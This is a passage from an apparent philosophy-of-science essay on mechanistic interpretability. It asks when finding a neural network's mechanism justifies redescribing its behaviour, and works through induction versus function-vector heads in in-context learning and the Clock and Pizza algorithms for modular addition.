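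This example comes from a single field, and the record only partly fits his conclusion. Malenka and Bear cited differences in the "properties and mechanisms" of the various forms, so they apparently used both to distinguish them. Researchers also named the standard form "NMDAR-dependent LTP", after a receptor. Perhaps the receptor is just a convenient label for a group they distinguish by its triggers, but a mechanist could reasonably say that the name reflects how they sort the cases.

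Research on kinesin provides an independent example of recharacterizing a phenomenon without a mechanistic explanation. Kinesin is a protein with two "heads" that carries cargo along filaments inside cells. In 1989 experimenters suggested that it walks hand over hand, meaning that the heads coordinate and at least one always holds on. In 2002 another group used twisting forces to tell the possible gaits apart, rejected the hand-over-hand description, and proposed that kinesin moves like an inchworm. Further experiments showed that it limps, and the field settled on an asymmetric hand-over-hand walk. Researchers kept the old phrase but gave it a more specific meaning, based on measurements of the movement rather than an account of how the molecule produces it. This example doesn't show that a mechanistic explanation never justifies recharacterization.

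### When a mechanism contradicts the description

Colaço thinks a mechanism can justify revising a characterization in exceptional cases, when researchers can show independently that the mechanism's starting or finishing conditions are inconsistent with it. For example, they might discover that whatever starts the mechanism can't occur together with the precipitating conditions they had listed. That would be evidence against the listed conditions, so they should reject the characterization. To revise it, they would also need to know which conditions to list instead.

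He expects such cases to be unusual, because people who know that two mechanisms differ rarely know how the mechanisms' inputs and outputs relate to the stated conditions and features. Such cases may be more common in neural networks. Some transformers restrict each attention head to a window of recent tokens. Suppose a researcher has written that a model names the capital of a country mentioned anywhere in a long document. She then finds that information about the country reaches the answer only through one head with a window of 1,000 tokens, and that no other component relays it. The model therefore can't use a country mentioned 5,000 tokens earlier. Her description is wrong, and the window size shows that she should limit it to countries mentioned in the last 1,000 tokens.

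The conclusion depends on her claim that there is no other route, and such claims have often been wrong. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup name movers took over when Wang and colleagues removed the heads that seemed to be doing the copying. Running the model on long documents would settle the question in minutes, so she has little reason to rely on the inference alone.

### What a mechanist can reply

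Finding two mechanisms does not always mean that there are two phenomena. A mechanist might disagree on the grounds that every phenomenon has exactly one mechanism, and Colaço considers two versions of this view. The first treats it as a rule for dividing phenomena, but such a rule doesn't help with prediction or control because it separates cases that behave identically. The second claims that different mechanisms must produce some relevant difference in behavior. This is false in general, because many differences between mechanisms don't affect the features that a characterization lists.

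A better reply is to question the distinction between mechanisms and conditions. Craver lists the poison tetrodotoxin as an inhibiting condition of the action potential. By the same standard, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors is an inhibiting condition for some forms of LTP but not others. For almost any two mechanisms, researchers can find an intervention that disrupts one but not the other. If all such interventions count as conditions, a difference in mechanism is nearly always also a difference in conditions, and Colaço's first step rarely applies.

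This reply is persuasive in medicine, where people actually take drugs that block receptors. In a neural network, it leads to strange results if ablations count as conditions. Removing the three name movers would be a condition under which the IOI behavior continues by other means. A researcher would then have to say that GPT-2 small has one behavior that depends on name movers and another that depends on their backups, even though the model completes the same sentences with the same names. It seems better to count only differences in the input as conditions, unless the researcher wants to edit the model, because someone who plans to delete a head needs to know which answers depend on it.

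The mechanists' strongest argument is that nobody can test every input, so two mechanisms that agree on every prompt in a study may still differ on others. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, support this concern with the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake, but the researchers who reported it also found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

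The example shows how valuable a mechanism can be for deciding what to test, but the misclassified apple is the evidence that "CLIP recognizes the object in the picture" is an inaccurate description. If CLIP had classified labeled apples correctly, perhaps because later layers reduced the writing's influence, the same neurons would not have justified a new description.

A mechanist can ask what researchers should do when no test is possible. If a neuroscientist cannot run the decisive experiment on living patients, a known difference in mechanism may be the best evidence she will ever have. Colaço's advice to suspend judgment applies only as long as researchers can get more evidence. Neural network researchers usually can. Kästner and Crook point out that these researchers know the architecture and every learned weight, and can perform any experiment they can think of with complete precision.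 These advantages make mechanisms easier to find, but they also leave researchers little excuse for changing a description without testing the new one.

### How purposes affect the number of mechanisms

Craver later weakened his own principle. In 2009 he wrote that decisions about which mechanisms matter when splitting or lumping kinds depend partly on human perspective, and that no degree of abstraction is objectively right for classifying mechanisms. Philosophers call this kind of view conventionalism.

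Whether the two heads that supply capitals count as one mechanism or two depends on how abstractly a researcher describes them. They are two mechanisms if classified by component, one for European countries and one for the others, but they may be a single mechanism if classified by what they do, since each head copies the capital from the position of the country's name to the end of the sentence. Both descriptions are correct, but if a behavior must be split whenever dissociable mechanisms produce it, only the first description requires a split.

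Interpretability tools make the same problem measurable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to re-express a model's activity as a large set of simpler patterns, called features (a different sense from the features of a phenomenon). Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. They could choose how many features to extract, and extracting fewer gave a coarser picture of the same layer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss "feature splitting", in which one feature breaks up into several at a finer setting. They question whether a network has a single true decomposition, and argue that the best level of description depends largely on the researchers' goals. If every split in the mechanism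 required a split in the behavior, the number of behaviors would depend on a setting of the tool.

The phenomenon determines which parts belong to a mechanism, so researchers need to describe the phenomenon before they can count its mechanisms. The count is therefore not a fully independent check on their description.

Conventionalism affects Colaço's view too, because whether two sets of outputs have the same features depends on how large a difference the researcher tolerates. If a model names European capitals correctly 96 percent of the time and other capitals 94 percent of the time, one researcher may call that the same behavior and another may not. Colaço accepts that purposes matter, and he calls accuracy a popular convention. But he replies that the conventions for describing a phenomenon need not be the ones for explaining it. A field can have good reasons to distinguish two mechanisms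 and equally good reasons to describe what they produce as one phenomenon.

This answer seems right, and it leaves the mechanists with more work to do. Both sides have to choose either a level of abstraction or a tolerance, and the facts then determine the rest. But choosing a tolerance already means judging which differences in behavior matter. A mechanist must also argue that the chosen level of abstraction is relevant to the behavior, most obviously by showing that it predicts a difference in outputs. Conventionalism therefore weakens "mandates" to something closer to "suggests", which is roughly what Colaço had proposed.

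### What philosophers have written about neural networks

Several philosophers have applied the new mechanist account of explanation directly to neural networks. Rabiza argues that researchers can explain deep networks with three strategies familiar from biology. They break a system's performance into simpler operations (decomposition), assign these operations to parts of the network (localization), and rebuild the mechanism to check their understanding (recomposition). He answers the objection that a network is an abstract mathematical object, and therefore not a genuine mechanism, by arguing that researchers can treat an account of its functions as a mechanism sketch that leaves out some physical details.

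Kästner and Crook recommend much the same strategies, and both works use the same main example, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons in it that seemed to detect curves. To check whether the neurons instead detected particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves regardless of fill or color. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same algorithm, and this copy responded to images much as the original did. They used experiments to choose between two descriptions of a component, without revising their description of what InceptionV1 as a whole does, which is to classify images.

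Williams and colleagues come closer to addressing when to revise a behavior's description. They argue that interpretability researchers underuse purely behavioral methods, and that studying outputs can reveal new phenomena to explain as well as constrain hypotheses about the mechanism. They recommend looking at edge cases, patterns of breakdown, and the behavioral "signatures" that distinguish one algorithm from another.

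They also recount some research on introspection in language models that looks like recharacterization, although they present it as conceptual clarification. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could make accurate reports by inferring them from general knowledge about systems like itself, without special access to its own states. Researchers responded with a stricter test, in which a model had to predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on its outputs. Later, philosophers distinguished the ability to notice that someone has altered the model's internal state from the ability to tell what the alteration was about, and argued that the existing results supported only the first ability. At each stage, the description of the phenomenon narrowed because of a conceptual distinction or a better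 test, not because someone had found the mechanism.

None of the three works discusses whether researchers should revise their description of a behavior after finding its mechanism. Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, cite Bechtel and Richardson's book for decomposition and localization, and say that researchers refine their hypotheses about components as they learn more. None of them discusses the book's claim that the phenomenon itself may change. Researchers who want guidance on whether to revise a description have to adapt it from the debate about biology.

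### A decision procedure

The procedure below follows Colaço on what counts as evidence and the mechanists on where to look for it.

1. **Check the mismatch.** The test may be at fault or the circuit may lack parts. Change the replacement values, ablate connections as well as whole heads, and search for missing components. If the mismatch disappears, there is no reason to doubt the description.
2. **Suspend judgment.** Leave the description as it is, but stop relying on it as established. Write down what difference in the model's outputs the mismatch would lead one to expect, and how large that difference must be to matter.
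3. **Test the behavior.** Run the full model, without ablation, on new prompts chosen to reveal the expected difference. Include prompts on which the behavior should occur according to the description and prompts on which it should not.
4. **Decide.** Choose among the five outcomes in the table. If the results are unclear, continue to suspend judgment and run more tests.

| Result of the behavioral test | Decision | Example |
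|---|---|---|
| No difference large enough to matter | Keep | European and other capitals are equally accurate under every change to the prompt |
| Two groups of cases differ in several features or conditions | Split | The groups differ in accuracy, in typical errors, and in which wordings cause failure |
| Two descriptions turn out to have the same features and conditions | Merge | "Capital of" and "government sits in" prompts succeed and fail on the same countries in the same ways |
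| The features are right but occur under other conditions than stated | Change the conditions | The model names capitals correctly, but only if the country appears in the last 1,000 tokens |
| No stable features under any conditions the researcher can state | Drop | Small changes in wording alter the answers in no predictable way |

In the example with two heads, the researcher knows that one responds to European countries and the other to the rest. This difference alone does not justify splitting the description, because the original covers all countries and remains accurate if the model gives the right capital for all of them. To justify a split, she needs a change to the prompt that affects the two groups of countries differently. Suppose she puts a long paragraph before the question, and accuracy falls from 96 to 95 percent for European countries but from 94 to 61 percent for the others.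 Describing the model as naming capitals regardless of context would then be wrong.

She still has to choose between splitting the behavior and changing its conditions. If only the long paragraph separates the groups, it is simpler to keep one behavior and add that it becomes unreliable for non-European countries in long prompts. A split is worth the extra complexity if the groups also differ in other ways, such as the errors the model makes or how it reacts to misspelled names, because knowing a country's group then helps predict many things. Some researchers have proposed a split for in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples and other material in its prompt.

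A researcher who keeps her description of the behavior accounts for the mismatch by revising her account of the mechanism, which now has two routes to the same result. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, are a well-known candidate for this kind of revision. Evidence for merging behaviors under one description also has to be behavioral. Shared components aren't sufficient, since one attention head can contribute to several behaviors that have little else in common.

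Suspension needs a stopping point, or a researcher could avoid a decision forever. If she tests $n$ randomly chosen prompts and none of them deviates from the description, the largest deviation rate $p$ that she can't exclude with 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 300 prompts without a deviation, she can say that the description fails on at most about 1 percent of prompts of that type. This holds only for the type of prompt she sampled, which is why it matters that she used the mechanism to choose where to look.

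Writing down an expected difference and a tolerance beforehand makes it harder for a researcher to fit the description to the circuit, but it can't establish that a new description is an improvement. Philosophers of science such as Imre Lakatos and Hasok Chang offer separate criteria for judging that.

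## Splitting one behavior into two: in-context learning

In-context learning lets a model adapt to its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that another kind of head matters more. The two teams measured different things and called both in-context learning, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

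### The induction circuit

Suppose a model reads "blue cat red dog blue" and has to predict the next token. "Cat" followed "blue" last time, so "cat" is a reasonable guess. An induction circuit produces this guess in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "cat" now also records that "blue" came before it.
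2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last "blue". Its keys come from the information that the earlier head copied, so the query matches the position that "blue" preceded, which is the position of "cat".
3. The induction head copies "cat" to the last position, which raises the logit of "cat" as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers, because before the first step the vector at "cat" contains no information about "blue".

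Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied this circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which they trained to supply the label of one item from a list of labeled items. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training changes only 19 independent numbers, however large the model is. The three that grew large correspond to the three steps above. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner.

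The circuit compares tokens with each other instead of storing pairs such as "blue cat", so it also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

### The definition of an induction head

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models without MLPs, where they could work out the mechanism from the weights. Olsson and colleagues, several of whom had done that work, admit that they had been "a bit vague" about the definition. They had found behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and they called any head in that cluster an induction head.

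In 2022 they wanted to study large models, in which MLPs make the weights much harder to analyze. They therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must have two properties:

- *Prefix matching:* it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying:* its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

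In ordinary text, a head might attend to the right word just because it is a plausible continuation, so the tokens are random. Heads have both properties to varying degrees, but some clearly stand out.

More than one mechanism can satisfy this definition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second one, in which an earlier head attends from the last "blue" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. Defining induction heads by the previous token head would exclude this case.

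"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes the "fuzzy" version as a hypothesis about large models, not as part of the definition of an induction head. Under this hypothesis, some heads match and copy by similarity. If "cat" followed "blue" earlier in the text, a later token resembling "blue" could lead such a head to promote a token resembling "cat". The paper gives examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation should come next. Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number indicates whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. From each colon, this head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also passed the test on random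 tokens, so they were induction heads in the strict sense.

Later researchers have often used only half of the 2022 definition. Yin and Steinhardt score a head by its attention alone, and so does *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), using a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated twice. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to. They did not count these as induction heads, but the heads would qualify under a score based on attention alone.

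These revisions all concern the label on a component. Researchers could have made every one of them without changing their description of in-context learning.

### Two conceptions of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues found two conceptions of in-context learning in the literature and stated which one they chose. The researchers who introduced GPT-3 in 2020 used the term for few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and then completes a new one. In work on how models improve with size, the term refers to models predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it.

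Researchers measure the second kind with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. They called the result the in-context learning score, and Yin and Steinhardt later renamed it the token-loss difference. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, it is

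$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are averages over many texts. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 10 percent at position 50 and 15 percent at position 500, then $D = 2.30 - 1.90 = 0.40$. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms.

The researchers picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token, a model can usually identify the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token text. The other positions they tried gave similar results.

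| | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Worked examples of one task, then a new case | Ordinary text |
| Metric | Share of correct answers | Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 |
| What the researcher must choose | The tasks | The two positions |
| Main drawback | The result depends on the tasks | The result does not isolate any particular ability |

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that few-shot learning had received more attention, but they preferred falling loss because it measures a model's overall use of context without depending on a selection of tasks. They also assumed the two were linked, describing few-shot learning as the close-up view and general loss as the distant view, which "on average correlates with these tasks". The later dispute is largely about how strong that correlation is.

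### Six arguments for induction heads

Their evidence came from 34 transformers, which they examined at many points during training, and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They made six arguments:

1. *Timing.* Induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Neither change occurs in one-layer models.
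2. *Changing the architecture.* The researchers altered some models so that each position's key could include part of the previous position's key. This lets a single layer do the work of two. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.
3. *Ablation.* In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on the induction heads.
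4. *Examples.* Some induction heads in large models also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. *Mechanism.* A head that looks up what happened last time should predict better as it gets more text to search, and the same mechanism could work on abstract features.
6. *Continuity.* Large models go through the same changes as small ones, so the mechanism is probably the same.

The researchers also graded their evidence by the type of model and by how much they were claiming:

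| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models, and it describes another possible explanation for why induction heads form just as in-context learning improves. Models might be learning at that point to combine the outputs of heads in different layers, which could produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. The paper also presents its case that induction heads drive in-context learning as stronger for the moment when they form than for the end of training.

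Two of their observations raise questions about the measure. After the early jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted tokens better everywhere, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so comparing positions 50 and 500 mostly missed it. In the small attention-only models, ablating most non-induction heads increased the token-loss difference. The researchers suggest that such damage makes the model worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more room for context to help. A model can therefore get a higher score by becoming worse at predicting early tokens.

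### Function-vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two groups independently proposed another mechanism for in-context learning. They found that the outputs of certain attention heads carry a compact summary of the task in a prompt, which one of the groups called a function vector. Adding the vector for "give the antonym" to a model's activity on a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms. These researchers averaged over many prompts to get the vector, whereas *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts one from a single prompt.

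Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Each head's induction score was measured by giving the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. The score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token right after the current token's earlier occurrence, averaged over 1,000 such sequences.

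The function-vector score measures a causal effect. For an antonym task, the researchers first averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". They then shuffled the answers, giving prompts like "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", which no longer show what the task is. Finally, they replaced the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the stored average and recorded how much the score of the right answer, "small", increased:

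$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. The score is averaged over many tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

The top 2 percent of heads on each score were mostly different. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had between 5 and 15 percent. Function-vector heads also tended to sit in slightly deeper layers. But the scores were related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and the typical induction head likewise had a high function-vector score.

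### Removing each kind of head

This relation complicates ablation, because a researcher who removes the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors, and may attribute the damage to the loss of induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and removed between 1 and 20 percent of a model's heads at a time.

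They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which lowered it more than removing random heads. With exclusion, the effect of removing induction heads nearly vanished. In models with more than a billion parameters, it was about as small as the effect of removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

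In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the gap between them widened as models grew. This weakens the 2022 argument from continuity, at least for few-shot learning.

In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt summarize this as the opposite of the accuracy result, which is a slight oversimplification because the gap shrank as the models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. That is surprising, since the 2022 ablations had found their strongest effects in small models. However, the earlier models without MLPs were a different kind of network, and the 2022 ablations did not exclude function-vector heads.

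Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from the earlier one: the choice of measure, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models. They consider the measure the most important.

The comparison somewhat favored function-vector heads. They were selected for their causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas induction heads were selected for an attention pattern on random tokens, and both were then judged by few-shot accuracy. Testing on new tasks kept a head from qualifying because of one particular task, but it didn't remove this advantage. The experiment also excluded heads that scored high on both measures, so it can't establish which of the two abilities makes those heads useful.

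### What warranted the split

Yin and Steinhardt propose keeping the name "in-context learning" for few-shot learning and calling the other measure the token-loss difference. They support this with their findings that the mechanisms differ and that the measures respond differently when heads are removed.

On Colaço's rule, a difference in mechanisms is a reason to test a description but not to replace it, so the case for a split has to come from the measures. The second finding is that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on one set of heads and the token-loss difference depends more on another. Although accuracy and loss are computed from a model's outputs, this finding is evidence about mechanisms because the outputs come from an ablated model. As with the IOI name movers, ablations don't count as conditions of the behavior.

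Better evidence comes from intact models, and some of it was available in 2022. The token-loss difference was almost the same in models of very different sizes, but Olsson and colleagues cite research in which abilities such as arithmetic appeared abruptly as models grew. The two measures also develop differently during training. The token-loss difference jumped early and then stayed level, while few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about the time induction heads formed and kept rising gradually throughout training. Someone who estimated a model's few-shot accuracy from its token-loss difference alone could therefore be badly wrong.

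These comparisons combine results from different groups of models, so they are less conclusive than a single study would be. Measuring both quantities in the same intact models at the same points in training would be simple, and would show whether the two quantities rank the models in the same order.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. It compares three language models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with about 3 billion parameters, another began with few layers and grew by duplicating some of them, and the third used one block of layers twice. The grown and looped models beat the ordinary one on both measures. Their predictions improved more from early to late tokens, and they did better on few-shot arithmetic problems.

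They gave conflicting results on how well the models predict text. The model with the repeated block had a higher loss than the ordinary model even at the end of a text. It improved more partly because it started with a higher loss. The 2022 ablations had already exposed this weakness in the measure. Kapl and colleagues call the two measures "related but distinct", which seems accurate given the evidence so far.

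The split is justified by behavioral evidence, not by the discovery of function-vector heads. The two descriptions had different conditions and features from the start, since one applies to prompts with worked examples and the other to ordinary text. Researchers could use one name for both as long as they believed that a result about one would carry over to the other. Yin and Steinhardt gave other researchers good reason to stop believing this. Studying the heads helped them decide where to look, and they found that the two behaviors follow different curves over training and model size.

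### A defense of the 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues can reply that nobody has refuted them. They stated which conception of in-context learning they were using and why, and they claimed only that induction heads "might" be responsible for most of it. On their own measure, the 2025 ablations partly support them, because induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The claim sounds false today largely because Yin and Steinhardt use a different name for what Olsson and colleagues called in-context learning. The change is sensible, since most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, but a reader who knows only the new usage will misread the 2022 paper.

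This defense works for the narrow claim, but less well for the hopes that Olsson and colleagues attached to that claim. Their fourth argument relies on heads that translate text and sort examples into categories. Translation and sorting are much closer to few-shot tasks than to falling loss in ordinary text. If the 2022 hypothesis concerned only the token-loss difference, these heads would do little to support it.

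Researchers could also appeal to the fuzzy version of induction and argue that function-vector heads complete patterns by analogy, as it predicted. This would save the broader claim but mean giving up the 2022 definition, because most function-vector heads are not among the heads that match prefixes best on random tokens. Without the prefix-matching requirement, researchers would need another test to distinguish fuzzy induction from other uses of context.

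Muşat and colleagues have since added to the confusion. They credit the 2022 study with tracing most of a transformer's in-context learning to induction heads, but they use the term for a third task, supplying the label of an item that already appears in the prompt. An induction head is enough for this task because it can copy the answer from the prompt. The answer to a new antonym question usually doesn't appear there. A result about one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other, even though both involve examples followed by a question.

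### One mechanism growing out of another

Evidence from training is a reason to keep the two behaviors together. Yin and Steinhardt examined the seven Pythia models at eight points during their 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction.

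The researchers offer two conjectures. One is that induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads, and that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more effective one. The other is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall only because their attention has more than one use. They favor the first because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage to in-context learning. But the first conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. They suggest preventing induction heads from forming during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

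Few-shot accuracy starts to improve about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads appear, so something else must cause the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidate. If they are responsible, the main mechanism behind few-shot learning changes during training, and the 2022 account might be correct early in training but not for fully trained models.

Even so, a shared origin is weak support for a shared description. A frog develops from a tadpole, but describing the two together would lead to bad predictions about what frogs eat. The history of a model's heads is neither a feature nor a condition of the trained model's behavior. The shared origin would matter if researchers wanted to describe how the use of context develops. They could then reasonably treat falling loss and few-shot learning as stages of one process, and study them with training checkpoints instead of finished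 models.

The history also varies with how researchers build the network. In the grown model of Kapl and colleagues, strong induction heads descended mostly from heads that already behaved as induction heads before the layers around them were duplicated. Removing the highest-ranked induction heads lowered few-shot performance and raised the loss on late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads remained important in the grown and looped models. Induction heads therefore tend to be linked to the token-loss difference, and function-vector heads to few-shot accuracy, but the strength of this tendency depends on the architecture.

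### Further divisions

More recent studies divide the heads further, but not all of them give a reason to divide the behavior. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models that had to infer a hidden rule from four labeled examples. Among the heads that responded to the labels, Wang found "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which work against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

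The writer and canceller roles depend on the task. One group of cancellers supported the right answers when Wang tested it on antonyms, but still worked against them on countries and capitals. The finding therefore doesn't justify splitting few-shot learning into two kinds, but it is a reason for caution about ablations. In one model, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Similarly, a group of induction heads could have little overall effect on few-shot accuracy because its members push in opposite directions.

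*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds "context matching heads" to the induction mechanism. These heads help a model infer which rules currently determine the order of tokens. When the researchers removed them, the induction heads attended to the right tokens less often. Induction heads evidently depend on more than a previous token head when sequences are complicated, but this is compatible with either view of in-context learning.

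The division most relevant to the split is between copying tokens and copying words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that models often break a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, which is of little use for translation because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens.

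They looked for heads that copy a whole word at once, which they call concept induction heads. A head that carries the whole word should make both the next token and the one after it more likely. They therefore patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence into one without the repetition, and measured the change in the probability of the word's second token. To find token induction heads, they used the same method with random tokens and measured the change in the probability of the first token. They thus selected both kinds of head by causal effect, which avoids the uneven comparison in Yin and Steinhardt's 2025 ablations.

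In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two rankings had few top heads in common. Token induction heads attend to the next token, and concept induction heads to the end of the next word. The researchers then removed each kind while the models worked through lists of ten words:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
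| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

These results are for Llama-2-7b. Two other models behaved similarly, but removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

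Function-vector heads play another role in translation. The researchers took the outputs of these heads from a French-to-English prompt and patched them into a German-to-Russian one. The model then gave the German word's meaning in English. When they patched concept induction heads between two such prompts, the output language stayed the same but the word changed. So function-vector heads carry the translation task, and concept induction heads carry the word being translated. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since in each of the two Llama models one head ranked highest on both scores.

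This supports part of the split. A model can lose its ability to copy random tokens and still translate, so few-shot translation does not depend mainly on the heads that meet the 2022 definition. But Feucht and colleagues did not measure the token-loss difference, and they found that a kind of induction does contribute to few-shot tasks. Their results therefore don't justify attributing falling loss to induction and few-shot learning to function vectors. The boundary between the mechanisms also shifts during training. For example, some concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7b were good at copying tokens earlier in training.

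The last row of the table shows the risk of splitting a behavior too readily. The model can still copy English words after losing either kind of head, because it can copy them token by token or as whole words, and both methods give the same answers.

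## Keeping one behavior when two mechanisms seem to produce it

Networks trained on modular addition accept so few inputs that researchers can test every one, so the mechanists' worry about untested inputs does not arise. Researchers have also proposed two mechanisms for these networks, which makes them a good test of whether two mechanisms can produce one behavior.

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because 14 is two hours past 12. With a modulus of $p$, the answer is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Each network turns each number into a vector and assigns a logit to each of the 59 possible answers.

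Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a similar network and found that it adds numbers roughly as a clock does. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Clock algorithm. They also described a second, the Pizza algorithm, in networks that answer just as accurately.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number the network learns during training. On an ordinary clock, $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so neighboring numbers are 30 degrees apart.

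The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

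The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead, which gives the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on one line through the center, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on a different line, through 1.5 and 7.5. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The score is

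$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

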